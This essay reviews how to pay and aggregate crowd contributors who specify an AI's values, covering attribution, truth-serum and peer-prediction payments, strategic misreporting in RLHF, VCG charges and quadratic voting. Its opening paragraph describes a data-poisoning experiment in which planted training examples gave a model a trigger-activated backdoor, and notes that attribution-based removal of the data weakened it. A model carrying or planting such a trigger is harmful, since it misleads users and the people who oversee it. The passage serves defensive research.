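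Tracing is already good enough for some purposes other than payment. Li and colleagues planted training examples that made a model give wrong answers 80.9% of the time when it saw a trigger. After they removed the 10% of training data that their best method ranked as most responsible, the trigger worked only about 5% of the time. A developer could use a method like this to find harmful contributions, but it would need a fair score for every contributor to pay people.

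That experiment also shows why influence is a poor basis for pay. The most influential examples were the ones someone had planted to do damage, so even a perfect tracing method would have given them the most credit. Similarly, Deep Funding's most influential juror was the one with the most extreme numbers.

Attribution researchers are cautious about using it to decide pay. *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (2026) warns that scores alone do not establish that anyone is entitled to compensation. Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues (2026), in *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models*, call the problem "still largely unsolved" and add that companies would have to disclose their training data, which commercial services don't do.

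Wührl and colleagues also point out that some kinds of payment don't need fine-grained attribution. A company can pay for a whole collection under a blanket licence, just as it can pay every contributor the same fee. Recognition is different, because people can't build a reputation on work that others can't connect to them. When a project merges statements into written rules, it can make that connection without any tracing by recording which statements went into each principle. A similar record of comparisons would show who made each one, but not how it affected the chatbot.

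## Does paying for agreement silence minority answers?

An organiser who can't measure how much a contributor changed the model can still judge that person's answers one at a time. The easiest way is to check whether each answer matches someone else's. This flags people who click at random, but also people with unusual values.

Researchers have designed payments meant to reward honesty rather than agreement. Nobody seems to have tried one on people specifying an AI's values, so the evidence comes from mathematics, simulations and surveys on other subjects.

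### What a contributor earns by agreeing

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether she should move her elderly father into a care home. Answer A is that she should think of her own health too, and answer B is that children owe their parents care at home. If all contributors chose honestly, 60% would pick A and 40% would pick B.

Organisers have good reason to check the answers. Schoenegger and Verheyen, in *Taking A Closer Look At The Bayesian Truth Serum*, cite studies in which about 10% of participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk failed attention checks, and they argue that flat pay encourages people to finish as fast as they can. A common remedy is to use reference questions, whose answers the organisers have already decided. They mix a few in with ordinary questions and drop anyone who gets too many wrong. If the organisers used the care-home question and decided that A was right, 40% of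 contributors would fail it for answering honestly.

A selection test can also screen out minority answers before the work starts. For InstructGPT, published in 2022, OpenAI favoured applicants who agreed with its researchers. Suppose a test asks applicants 20 questions and requires them to match the researchers on at least 15. People who share the researchers' outlook match them 85% of the time, and everyone else 65% of the time. About 93% of the first group would pass, but only 25% of the second. If the second group made up 40% of the applicants, it would make up only 15% of the people hired, even if everyone answered honestly.

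OpenAI's 2025 survey looked for disagreements instead of screening them out, but *Towards Query-Agnostic RAG Evaluation* (2026) still filtered workers by approval rate. On a values project, that filter could exclude people whose opinions earlier clients had rejected.

Organisers can also pay contributors for matching one another instead of an answer key. Suppose 40% of people prefer B, the rest prefer A, and a contributor who prefers B gets $1 if her answer matches that of one other person, picked at random. If others answer honestly, she earns 40 cents on average by picking B and 60 cents by picking A. A $1 bonus for matching the majority reduces her reward for honesty further. Among 11 other people, B wins a majority about 25% of the time, so she earns about 25 cents on average by picking B and 75 cents by picking A. Among 101 other people, picking B earns her about 2 cents. If everyone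 who prefers B picks A for the higher expected payment, the organisers will record unanimous support for A.

*Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and colleagues, 2025) explains that paying people for matching answers, or "output agreement", encourages honest answers only if people on each side believe their own answer is the most common one. Many people do believe this. *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* (Weaver and Prelec, 2013) describes a 1977 experiment in which students who were willing to walk around campus wearing a "Repent" sign gave higher estimates of how many others would. So an agreement bonus will probably silence mainly those who know that their view is a minority one.

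### The Bayesian truth serum

Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, proposed paying people for answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted. This is a form of peer prediction, which scores a report by its statistical relation to other people's reports when no correct answer is available. It works like this:

1. Each contributor picks an answer and predicts what share of the group will pick each one.
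2. The organiser calculates the actual share for each answer and the average prediction. (The average is a geometric mean, so the averages for A and B may not add up to exactly 100%.)
3. Each contributor gets an information score for the answer they picked:

   ln(actual share / average predicted share)

4. Each contributor also gets a prediction score, which adds up the following over all the answers:

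   actual share × ln(their predicted share / actual share)

Suppose 40% of the group pick B, but the average prediction was that 30% would. Everyone who picked B gets an information score of ln(40/30) = 0.29, and everyone who picked A gets ln(60/70) = −0.15, so the minority answer earns more. The prediction score is zero for a perfect prediction and negative for any other. A contributor who predicted 30% for B loses 0.02, while one who predicted 10% loses 0.31.

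This is supposed to make people honest because they treat their own opinion as some evidence of what everyone else thinks. Weaver and Prelec illustrate the argument with people who do and don't exaggerate their tax deductions. Suppose contributors who prefer B predict that 40% will pick it, and contributors who prefer A predict 25%. Someone who prefers B may know she is in the minority, but she expects A's supporters to underestimate B, so she expects the average prediction to be below 40% and B to be more popular than predicted. Someone who prefers A expects 75% to pick A, and expects B's supporters to pull the average prediction for A below that. Both therefore expect to earn most by being honest, although only one of the two answers can turn out more popular than predicted.

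An honest contributor can therefore still get a low score, as all of the 60% who prefer A would here. Weaver and Prelec compare this to an exam, where a wrong answer doesn't show that the student meant to get it wrong. But an exam has right answers, whereas A's supporters would score low only because the size of their group was predictable, so they might reasonably feel cheated.

### When the truth serum fails

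According to Prelec (2019), *“Truth serum” mechanisms for survey research*, the proof assumes that everyone starts with the same beliefs about how opinion might be divided, then adjusts them based on their own view. It also assumes that people with different views make different predictions, that the group is infinitely large, and that its members care only about their scores.

The assumption about different predictions could easily fail for a well-known controversy. If a newspaper has just reported that the public is split 60–40 on care homes, everyone will predict 60–40 whichever side they are on. Both answers then score ln(1) = 0, and an honest answer earns no more than a guess. The organisers would also have to hide their running totals until everyone had answered.

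The group might also overestimate the minority's size. If it predicts that 50% will pick B and only 40% do, B scores −0.22 and A scores 0.18. A contributor who prefers B but expects this would earn more by picking A. People could well overestimate small groups that get a lot of attention. The truth serum therefore protects a minority whose size people underestimate, but not one whose size they overestimate.

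In small groups, Prelec's method can also reward contributors for denying opinions they hold. Witkowski and Parkes (2014), in *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Small Populations*, give an example in which contributors think there is a 70% chance that four-fifths of people share a certain opinion, and a 30% chance that only a tenth do. In a very large group, a contributor who holds the opinion expects a score of 0.19 for reporting it and −0.24 for denying it. In a group of three, she expects −0.45 for reporting it and 0.30 for denying it.

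Witkowski and Parkes offer a version that works for any group of three or more. It takes a second person's prediction, moves it up or down depending on the contributor's answer, and scores the result by how well it forecasts a third person's answer. If the second person predicts 40% for B, a contributor who picks B raises that to 80%, and one who picks A lowers it to zero. In the same three-person case, an honest answer scores 0.79 and a dishonest one 0.66. Scores are never negative. However, the method handles only questions with two answers, and people must still start from the same beliefs. A later version drops the shared-beliefs requirement, but it has to question people both before and after they form an opinion, which might suit a product review but won't work for views on family duty that people have held for decades.

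The last assumption is the least plausible for value specification, because a contributor who cares how chatbots talk to the children of elderly parents may give up a few cents to influence the model.

### What happened when researchers tried it

Weaver and Prelec asked people which items they recognised from lists of things such as films, drinks brands, world leaders and scientific terms. A third of the items did not exist, so the researchers could identify false claims, whether dishonest or careless. In an experiment with 117 students, those on flat pay claimed to recognise 24% of the invented items. A bonus of 25 cents for each item they said they recognised raised this to 55%. Students who got both that bonus and truth-serum payments claimed only 16%. In another experiment that also paid a bonus for recognising items, people who had signed a solemn oath to tell the truth claimed 52% of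 the invented items, against 21% for people on the truth serum.

The students had to take the formula on trust. Their instructions said that an MIT professor had invented it and that it had appeared in *Science*. These claims could have made people more honest even if the payments had been meaningless, so the researchers gave another 27 people no explanation and told them only what each answer had earned. These people also claimed fewer invented items as they went along, so the payments seem to have had some effect.

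The experiment closest to a value judgment was a vote on whether everyone in a group should give $4 to the National Endowment for the Arts, which funds arts projects in the United States.

| What participants were told | Voted to donate |
|---|---|
| The vote is binding | 44% |
| The vote is hypothetical | 76% |
| The vote is hypothetical, with truth-serum pay | 47% |
| The same, after practising with truth-serum pay | 50% |

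People were much more generous when it cost them nothing, and truth-serum pay removed nearly all of that difference. Only 114 people took part across the four groups, so the percentages are rough, but a fall from 76% to about half is unlikely to be due to chance. In an earlier donation study by other researchers, the truth serum reduced this bias but did not eliminate it.

In *Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments*, Frank, Cebrian and colleagues (2017) found that the method also improved honesty in large online surveys where they knew roughly how honest answers would be distributed. The method changed the answers in a marketing survey too, but they did not know the honest distribution there, so they could not tell whether the answers had become more honest.

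The same problem affects questions about values, and there the results are less encouraging. Schoenegger and Verheyen gave 706 people in Britain seven statements, including some about the permissibility of torture, moral responsibility and free choice. One group got £1.15 for taking part. Another got the same payment plus the truth serum, with a £1 bonus for the top third of scores. In an earlier study by Schoenegger, the truth serum had changed the answers to four of these seven items. This time it made no significant difference to any of them, although one item, about modesty, narrowly missed the threshold (p = 0.007006, against a cut-off of 0.007). The researchers can't rule out small effects.

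A plausible explanation is that the people on flat pay had no reason to lie. They were strangers answering an online survey, and nobody was paying them to give a particular answer, such as approving of torture. By contrast, the truth serum had its clearest effects when people stood to gain from a false answer or could look generous for free.

Schoenegger and Verheyen also found weak evidence that predicting other people's answers can change a person's own. If so, the method might measure slightly different opinions from the ones people arrived with, even when used perfectly. Weaver and Prelec suggest asking only a small random group for predictions and using those to score everyone else, which saves most contributors some tedious work. This would also avoid the possible effect on those contributors' answers.

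### A carrot and a stick for comparisons

Comparisons allow a simpler approach that needs no predictions. Chen, Feng and Yu (2024), in *Carrot and Stick*, pay each contributor according to two other people's comparisons. Suppose there is a third answer to the care-home question, C, which suggests a trial stay. One contributor compares A with B. A second person compares C with B, and a third compares C with A. Each comparison counts as 1 if the person prefers the answer named first, and −1 if not. The first contributor's payment is

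(own answer × second person's answer) − (own answer × third person's answer)

The possible payments are:

| Second person prefers | Third person prefers | Pay for picking A | Pay for picking B |
|---|---|---|---|
| C to B | A to C | 2 | −2 |
| C to B | C to A | 0 | 0 |
| B to C | A to C | 0 | 0 |
| B to C | C to A | −2 | 2 |

A person is therefore paid for picking A when the other two people's choices put A above C and C above B. The idea is that if A is better than B, a third answer should be more likely to beat B than to beat A.

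Chen and colleagues prove that honesty is each contributor's best choice if everyone else is honest, and that no strategy pays more than honesty if all contributors follow the same one. Picking at random, or always picking the first answer, earns zero on average. If everyone reversed every answer, they would earn as much as they would by being honest, and no method of this kind can prevent that without outside information. The proofs mainly require the crowd's preferences to be strongly transitive, meaning that if most people prefer A to C and most prefer C to B, then an even larger majority prefers A to B. Many standard models of comparisons satisfy this, including the Bradley–Terry model behind much of RLHF.

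The researchers tested the rule on existing data by calculating what people would have earned, so nobody was paid or had a reason to lie. The first dataset contained 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi. With honest answers, 78.5% of people would have earned a positive amount, compared with about half if everyone had answered at random.

The other 21.5% would have earned nothing or lost money by honestly reporting their taste in sushi. Since reversing an answer reverses the payment, those who lost money would have earned more by reversing every answer. Many of them were probably unlucky, because each person's figure is an average over only 100 random draws, but some may have unusual tastes.

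The second test used a version of the rule for social networks that rewards people for agreeing with a friend and penalises them for agreeing with someone who isn't a friend. Chen and colleagues applied it to 1,892 users of the music site Last.fm, about 32% of whom listened to Lady Gaga. Users would have earned 0.37 on average for answering honestly about whether they listened to her, and almost nothing for answering at random.

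Fans whose friends were also fans would have done well, even though most users did not listen to the artist. A fan with no such friends would have lost about 0.64 by admitting they were a fan and gained about 0.64 by denying it. The rule also worked less well for less popular artists, and it can't encourage honesty at all when an artist has only one listener. It protects minorities whose members know one another, but leaves isolated people worse off than a flat fee would.

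### What if she knows that the crowd disagrees?

The theorem for comparisons implies that someone who prefers B can safely say so if she holds certain beliefs about other people. In Chen and colleagues' model, contributors are similar to one another, and each comparison is a noisy reading of a ranking the whole crowd shares. Someone who prefers B therefore concludes that the crowd probably does too.

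Now suppose she knows that it doesn't. The crowd prefers A to C and C to B, by 55% to 45% each time. If she picks A, her expected payment is

2 × (chance that C beats B − chance that C beats A) = 2 × (0.55 − 0.45) = 0.20

If she picks B, it is −0.20. She earns more by reversing her preference, and would earn even more by doing so if the crowd were less evenly divided. With majorities of 90%, she would lose 1.60 by answering honestly and earn 1.60 by lying. Adding a fixed amount to every payment would keep her from owing money but would not change which answer pays better.

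Chen and colleagues acknowledge the problem with the example of someone who buys every new gadget, but whose pay depends on two people who prefer cheap and reliable phones. They think their assumption is reasonable for judging the quality of a language model's answers, but that it may fail for polarised subjects such as politics. That seems right, and it rules out relying on the assumption for much of value specification. People broadly agree that a clear answer is better than a muddled one, but not about what children owe their parents, and those who hold a minority view on such a question usually know that they do.

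### Contributors who care about risk

Most of these methods guarantee only that honesty gives the highest score on average. That is enough if pay rises in proportion to the score, but not if the organisers pay a bonus to everyone above a certain score or drop everyone below one.

Zhang and colleagues show this with correlated agreement, a scoring method that rewards a contributor for agreeing with a peer on the same question and penalises her if her answer to one question matches the peer's answer to a different one. With only two questions, someone who gives the same answer to both always scores zero, while someone who answers honestly scores higher on average but sometimes gets −1. If the organisers drop anyone with a negative score, a contributor who needs the work is safer giving the same answer to both questions.

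Other methods can encourage people to claim minority views they don't hold. The peer truth serum, which is different from Prelec's, divides the payment for a match by the answer's known frequency, so matches on rarer answers pay more. In the care-home example, a match on B pays 1/0.4 = 2.5 and a match on A pays 1/0.6 = 1.67. A contributor who prefers B, and who thinks that 45% of other people do, expects 1.13 for picking B and 0.92 for picking A, so she expects to earn more by answering honestly even though she knows she is in the minority. But if the organisers pay a bonus only for scores above 2, nobody can win it by picking A, so even people who prefer A have a reason to pick B.

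Zhang and colleagues want a stronger guarantee, which they call stochastic dominance. Under it, a contributor who answers honestly has at least as good a chance of reaching any given score as she would with any other strategy. Her attitude to risk then doesn't matter, as long as she prefers higher scores. None of the older methods they examined offers this without strong assumptions about people's opinions.

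One fix is to use the score as the chance of winning a fixed prize. A score of 70% of the maximum gives a 70% chance, so anyone who wants the prize should aim for the highest average score. But the result then depends far more on luck than on effort. For a simple agreement score over 100 questions, a single draw makes the result ten times less sensitive to how hard someone worked. Holding a separate draw for each small batch of questions restores part of that sensitivity.

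The other fix, enforced agreement, is for questions with two answers. Suppose contributors say whether each of 100 chatbot replies is acceptable, and the organisers decide in advance to count exactly 50 yeses from each person. If someone says yes 70 times, the method changes 20 of those answers, chosen at random, to no before comparing her answers with a peer's. She therefore can't raise her pay by saying yes more often just because most people do. The organisers use the altered answers only to work out her pay, and can still train the model on the real ones. In simulations based on real labelling data, enforced agreement was the cheapest way to get a given amount of effort from people. The method's guarantee doesn't generally hold for questions with three or more answers.

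The truth-serum proofs also don't cover contests in which pay depends on rank. Such contests are easy to explain to people. Schoenegger and Verheyen paid their truth-serum bonus to the top third of participants, as did Weaver and Prelec in one of their experiments.

### Which methods protect a minority view?

A minority answer can come from someone who usually agrees with the majority or from someone who usually doesn't. Enforced agreement protects the first person. It assumes that her peer is more likely to say yes when she says yes than when she says no, which is true of most people on most subjects. But a devout contributor who judges 100 replies about family, sex and death alongside mostly secular peers might tend to approve of the ones they reject. She would then raise her score by reversing all her answers, as she would under the bonus-penalty rule. Neither method is suitable if organisers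 want to hear from her.

Prelec's truth serum is better for someone with a minority view, because it can reward an answer that she knows is unpopular. It needs a large group, a question for which nobody has published how answers split, and a majority that underestimates how many people agree with her. It also needs a record of who said what, since each person's pay depends on their answers. Weaver and Prelec warn that this makes the method hard to run anonymously, and that anonymity may encourage honesty more than the serum does when people could face stigma for their answers. Anonymity probably matters more than the payment formula to someone who could lose her job or family over her view.

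Paying by this formula also conflicts with openness. Weaver and Prelec think that explaining it in full may confuse people or encourage them to game it. A marketing firm can leave the formula partly unexplained, but a company that asks the public to help write rules for its AI will find it harder to persuade them that the process is fair if it doesn't fully explain how it pays them.

Flat pay requires none of these assumptions. It gives a contributor no financial reason to hide a minority view, whether or not she knows she holds one, as long as the organisers don't drop her for it later. It doesn't reward care, but reference questions with undisputed answers can partly make up for that. For value judgments, the truth serum is worth using mainly when people have some other reason to misreport, such as wanting to look more generous than they are, and when the group is large enough for the formula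 to work.

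## Can contributors gain by exaggerating what they want?

Even on flat pay, a contributor who cares how the finished model behaves may have a reason to misreport what she wants, because an honest answer may not give her the most influence. Most of the evidence is proofs and simulations. There is also one small experiment in which people voted on how a language model should behave, and a few studies of people making other decisions.

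Suppose Ana, Ben and Cal are deciding how freely a chatbot should answer questions about recreational drugs. At 0 it refuses them all, and at 1 it answers them all. Ana's ideal is 0.2, Ben's is 0.4 and Cal's is 0.6, and each wants the result to be as close to their own ideal as possible. If the organisers average honest reports, they get 0.4. But Cal can report 1.0 instead of 0.6, which raises the average to

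(0.2 + 0.4 + 1.0) / 3 = 0.53.

The others can misreport too. If Ana reports 0 and Cal reports 1, Ben gets exactly the 0.4 he wants by reporting 0.2, and then nobody gains by changing their report. The result is the same as if everyone had been honest, but the organisers' records are wrong about all three people. (The match is a coincidence. If Cal's ideal were 0.9, the honest average would be 0.5, and exaggeration would still lead to 0.4.)

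The median is the middle report. If the median sets the result, Cal can report anything from 0.4 to 1.0 and the result stays at 0.4, while a lower report would move it further from what he wants. This makes the median strategyproof, meaning nobody can get a result they like better by misreporting, whatever the others report.

People seem to notice the difference between averaging votes and taking the median, at least when it is easy to see. Puppe and Rollmann (2021), in *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems*, ran a lab experiment where people divided a budget between public projects. When the best strategy under averaging was easy to work out, participants voted for extremes, as theory predicts. Theory also predicts that people will often vote honestly under a median adjusted to fit the budget, but the results for that rule were mixed.

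### What the median gives up

The median doesn't depend on how far anyone is from the middle. If 51 people want 0 and 49 want 1, the median is 0 and the average is 0.49. A nurse who has seen people die because they couldn't get honest advice about drugs might sincerely want 1.0, but the median would be the same if she reported 0.5. The organisers can't tell a sincere 1.0 from a strategic one, so using the median to ignore Cal's exaggeration also means ignoring how far her view is from the middle.

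The median also allows stable outcomes in which people don't report honestly. If Ana, Ben and Cal all report 0, perhaps because each expects the others to, none of them can change the result alone, although all three would prefer 0.2. Rollmann, in *Voting over Resource Allocation*, points out that the median allows many stable outcomes, whereas averaging allows only one, and that one can't be improved for anyone without making someone else worse off. She also shows that these properties hold only when people are choosing a point on a single scale. Most questions about how a chatbot should behave involve several scales.

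### Lying with comparisons

A contributor who only picks the better of two answers can still misrepresent her preferences by choosing as someone with stronger or different views would. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies this case. In its model, every answer has a set of known features, and each contributor's satisfaction is a weighted sum of those features. The developer infers each contributor's weights from her comparisons, then looks for the behaviour that gives contributors the highest average satisfaction.

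One of their examples has two contributors and two possible replies. Suppose the features are frankness and kindness, and that Ana cares only about frankness and Ben only about kindness:

| Reply | Frankness | Kindness | Total if both are honest | Total if Ana pretends to dislike kindness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Blunt | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

If Ana and Ben both answer honestly, the developer chooses the balanced reply. If Ana answers as though she disliked kindness as much as she likes frankness, her answer cancels out Ben's preference, so the developer chooses the blunt reply. Ana's satisfaction rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and Ben's falls from 0.5 to 0.

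Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, under one recent method, a single strategic contributor who disagrees with everyone else can reduce the average benefit almost to zero. She does this by claiming a strong opinion about a feature that nobody, including her, cares about.

### Why strategyproof rules can do badly

This is hard to fix because of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, from the 1970s. It shows that if voters may rank the options in any order, a strategyproof voting rule must either always follow one particular voter or only ever choose between two options fixed in advance. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that any strategyproof form of RLHF could be turned into a strategyproof voting rule, so strategyproof RLHF faces the same restriction.

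Both kinds of rule can choose a reply much worse than the best one available. Suppose each of ten contributors has a favourite reply that is worth 1 to them and nothing to anyone else, and an eleventh reply is worth 0.99 to everybody. A dictator would choose their own favourite, giving an average of 0.1 instead of 0.99. A rule that picks between two fixed replies does even worse if nobody likes either of them. With k contributors, no strategyproof method can guarantee more than 1/k of the best possible average. For 1,000 contributors, the guarantee is at most a thousandth, though actual results may be better.

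The median of Ana's, Ben's and Cal's reports escapes the theorem because people with an ideal point on one scale can't rank the results in just any order. Cal, whose ideal is 0.6, can't prefer 0.2 to 0.4. Kleine Buening and colleagues look for a similar escape in RLHF with a method they call the "pessimistic median":

1. Estimate each contributor's weights from their comparisons, along with a margin of error.
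2. For each feature, take the median of the contributors' weights. Because the weights are uncertain, this gives a range of possible medians.
3. Score each way the model could behave by the worst result it could have within that range.
4. Choose the behaviour with the best of these worst-case scores.

If Ana pretends to hate kindness, she now moves the median weight on kindness no further than a mild dislike would. She may still gain a little because the estimates are imperfect, but the limit on her gain shrinks as she makes more comparisons, halving each time the number of comparisons quadruples.

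The method needs strong assumptions. The features must be known in advance, and satisfaction must be a weighted sum of them. Each contributor's comparisons must cover every sort of behaviour the model might end up with, including bad behaviour, because a contributor who lies could steer the model towards it. The developer must also be able to adjust each feature without affecting the others. This condition fails in the example of the blunt reply, where making the reply franker makes it less kind, and it probably fails for many disputes about values.

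The method is also hard to use with many contributors, because part of the bound on its error grows with their number. Doubling the number means asking each contributor for four times as many comparisons to keep that part constant. People in OpenAI's 2025 survey reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts each. The method is therefore a poor fit for a project that wants many contributors and only a little of each person's time.

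### Voting on each question separately

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, also assume weighted sums of known features, but leave aside the problem of estimating the weights. They prove that a developer can get a strategyproof result by settling each question with a vote that counts only which answer people prefer. Exaggerating then has no effect because the vote doesn't count how strongly people prefer an answer.

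A "random dictatorship" also gives contributors no reason to exaggerate. For each question, it picks a contributor at random and answers as that person would. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that a single model can reproduce this, on average, by varying its answers. They also show that ordinary RLHF approaches a rule of this kind if contributors always pick the answer they prefer and the training questions resemble those the model will face. For example, if 30 of 100 people prefer a one-sided answer, the model gives it 30% of the time. The model stops matching these proportions if the developer trains it harder towards the highest-scoring answer.

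Once again, people who honestly care more than others lose out. Suppose 90 people would mildly enjoy a chatbot's jokes about a religion, gaining 1 each, and ten believers would be hurt, losing 100 each. A majority vote would allow the jokes, for a total gain of 90 and a total loss of 1,000. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the harm from a random dictatorship has no upper limit in cases like this, where a small group feels strongly and a large group weakly disagrees.

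They then tested several rules on existing data, including Moral Machine choices and comparisons from 2,387 contributors to Meta's Community Alignment dataset. Such extreme cases did not arise, and the random dictatorship lost only a limited part of the possible benefit. But some Community Alignment contributors were still worse off than with a model that chose at random, whether the rule was the random dictatorship, ordinary RLHF, or one that maximised total satisfaction.

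A developer can prevent this by setting a floor on each person's satisfaction. In effect, anyone who would fall below the floor gets extra weight. Average satisfaction falls as the floor rises, mostly because a few people's views are hard to accommodate without making others less satisfied. A floor would protect the ten believers, but it would also give everyone else a reason to claim that they were badly hurt.

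### Charging people for their effect on others

Another approach lets people say how strongly they feel, but charges them for it. Under a Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payment, a standard tool in auction theory, each participant pays for the loss their preferences cause to everyone else:

charge = others' total benefit if this participant had stayed away − others' total benefit now

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, apply this to a company that trains one model for several groups, such as hospitals in the same city. They adjust the standard formula because training also penalises large departures from the original model. Leaving that adjustment aside, suppose three hospitals must share either a cautious chatbot or a frank one:

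| Hospital | Value of cautious version | Value of frank version | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $6,000 | $0 | $3,000 |
| B | $5,000 | $0 | $2,000 |
| C | $0 | $8,000 | $0 |

The cautious version wins by $11,000 to $8,000. Without A, the frank version would have won, and the other two hospitals would have had a combined benefit of $8,000. They now have $5,000, so A pays the $3,000 difference. C doesn't change the outcome, so it pays nothing. If C claimed the frank version was worth $12,000 to it, that version would win, but C would have to pay $11,000 for something worth $8,000 to it.

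Sun and colleagues prove that groups usually do better by lying about their preferences if nobody charges them. For example, a group that sees some value in every possible answer can gain by understating the value of its least favourite. The researchers trained versions of Llama 2, Meta's language model, to be harmless or funny, and made mixtures of the two. They simulated two groups, one wanting harmlessness and the other humour. Without the charge, a group got a model it liked better if it overstated its size or reported a more extreme preference. With the charge, each group did best by being honest in every case. No people took part, so the simulation shows that groups would gain by lying, but not whether people would actually lie.

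Calculating the charge takes a lot of computation because, like leave-one-out credit, it requires another training run for each participant. Sun and colleagues suggest either using models saved partway through the main run, which takes little extra computation but no longer guarantees honesty, or stopping each extra run early, which keeps the guarantee but can produce negative charges.

Groups can also gain by coordinating their exaggerations. If A and B each claim that the cautious version is worth $9,000, either of them alone would outbid C, so neither changes the result and neither pays anything.

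The larger problem for value specification is that the scheme measures how strongly people feel by how much they would pay. A patient with little money might offer $20 to stop a chatbot giving dangerous advice, while a drug company might offer millions to keep it recommending a product. Organisers could give every contributor a fixed sum at the start and deduct charges from it. This wouldn't affect honesty, because the sum doesn't depend on what anyone reports, but wealthy participants could still bid more than it.

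### More weight for people who were right

A project could instead let people earn influence by being accurate. Hao and Duan (2026), in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, propose a rule for services such as navigation apps. Workers state how likely it is that, say, a road is congested, and the company combines their answers using weights. When it learns the truth, it updates each weight:

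new weight = old weight × (1 − step size × squared error)

With a step size of 0.1, a worker who said 90% for a road that was congested keeps 99.9% of her weight, and a worker who said 30% keeps 95.1% of his. After 50 rounds like this, she would have about 12 times his weight.

Squaring the error gives workers a reason to be honest. A worker who thinks congestion is 60% likely has an expected error of 0.24 if he says 60%, and 0.40 if he says 100%. Cruder rules can reward exaggeration. In one of Hao and Duan's examples, a worker gets full weight for being within 0.2 of the truth, half for being within 0.5, and otherwise none. Under this rule, the same worker would expect a weight of 0.3 for saying 60% and 0.6 for saying 80% or more. Hao and Duan also prove that a well-known alternative called Hedge, which shrinks weights exponentially, can reward exaggeration. Using the median also encourages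 honesty here, but it never identifies the best worker.

All this relies on the organisers finding out the truth later. The company can check traffic records from nearly 40,000 sensors in California's roads, but no sensor can show whether a chatbot should joke about religion. If organisers used the majority's answer in place of the truth, they would be rewarding agreement again, this time with influence. Hao and Duan's proof also assumes that workers want weight for its own sake. A contributor who cares about the result might spend years earning weight with accurate answers on dull questions, then use it on the question that matters to her.

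The rule could still help with the factual side of a value question, such as how many users will follow a chatbot's advice about doses. It is less suitable for deciding what the chatbot should advise, partly because it aims to give most of the influence to the most accurate person.

### Influence for sale

Online communities organised around cryptocurrencies often give each member one vote per token. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, say it is widely recognised that this gives power to the rich.

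Quadratic voting is a popular alternative. One vote costs 1 token, two cost 4, and ten cost 100. Because each extra vote costs more than the last, people stop buying when the next one isn't worth the price. Someone who cares ten times as much as her neighbour should buy about ten times as many votes, for 100 times as many tokens. This lets a minority that feels strongly outvote a majority that doesn't. According to *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), the economists Lalley and Weyl proved that no other pricing rule works as well across all possible preferences, provided that each voter takes the price of influence as given.

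Square-root voting looks similar, but *DAO-enabled decentralized physical AI* (2026) explains that it simply converts the tokens someone holds into votes for a single decision. Nobody has to spend anything, so the votes reveal who has tokens more than who cares. The table shows what happens to large holders and to people with fake accounts:

| Tokens | Accounts | Votes at one per token | Votes under the square-root rule |
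|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 10,000 | 1,000 |

The square-root rule cuts the rich person's advantage from 100 times to ten, but splitting the tokens between 100 accounts restores the full advantage. Splitting also works under quadratic voting, since buying one vote with each of 100 accounts costs far less than buying 100 votes with one account. This pricing makes fake accounts more valuable, so *A Pattern Language for Blockchain Governance* (2022) seems wrong to suggest that quadratic voting prevents attacks with fake accounts because votes cost tokens. *Toward Web 4.0* reports research confirming the weakness and warns that it will become acute as AI agents make accounts cheap to create. It also cites work suggesting that quadratic voting is more vulnerable to bribery than one vote per token.

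Organisers can avoid the problem of wealth by giving everyone the same number of tokens and not letting them buy more. They would still have to check that each account belongs to a different person, and Allen and colleagues consider the available methods imperfect.

A more extreme idea is to let people burn money, or permanently destroy it, to give their wishes more weight in a shared dataset for training AI. This is appealing because claiming to want something badly would cost money, and because selfish wishes might cancel out. If weight rises in proportion to the money burned, people gain nothing by splitting their money among fake accounts. But one person who burns $10,000 then counts as much as 100 people who burn $100 each, and the burned money doesn't compensate those who lose.

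Selfish wishes may not cancel out either. Suppose a rule against steering users towards advertisers is worth $5 to each of a million people and would cost one retailer $1 million. Together, the users have five times as much at stake, but a user who burns $5 barely affects the model, so most will leave it to others. The retailer could burn $500,000 and still gain if that was enough to defeat the rule.

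In the closest test on AI behaviour, participants voted with free tokens. Sharma, Potter and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning AI with Public Values*, paid 114 Americans $30 each to discuss a language model's description of a clip from a 2020 presidential debate, then vote on how to improve it. Some participants used quadratic voting and others divided their tokens between the options. Within each group, either everyone had the same number of tokens or 20% of people had 80% of them.

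"Provide more specific facts" was the most popular option in all four conditions, receiving 33% to 43% of the average person's tokens. Sharma and colleagues say that concentrating the tokens narrowed the gap between two less popular options. The evidence for this is weak, because each condition had only about 30 people and the published averages appear to count everyone's split equally, however many tokens they had. There is clearer evidence that participants saw the process as more politically equal when everyone had the same number of tokens. Some participants doubted that any company would act on the vote, which would also have given them little reason to vote strategically.

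### Has anyone been caught exaggerating?

Nobody seems to have documented a contributor misreporting their views to steer a real AI value project. That is weak evidence of honesty, because organisers rarely know what contributors really think. Allen and colleagues also conclude that developers have explored community control of AI values but not put it into practice, so contributors have had little power to compete for.

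People act strategically in comparable systems. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, 2024) tested this with a custom music player and a survey. Nearly half of the participants said they change their behaviour in real life to influence what apps recommend, and some ignore things they like so that they won't see too many of them. These people were shaping their own recommendations, which gives them a much stronger motive than a share of the influence over a chatbot that everyone uses. There is also evidence of manipulation on Community Notes, where influence depends on a contributor's record.

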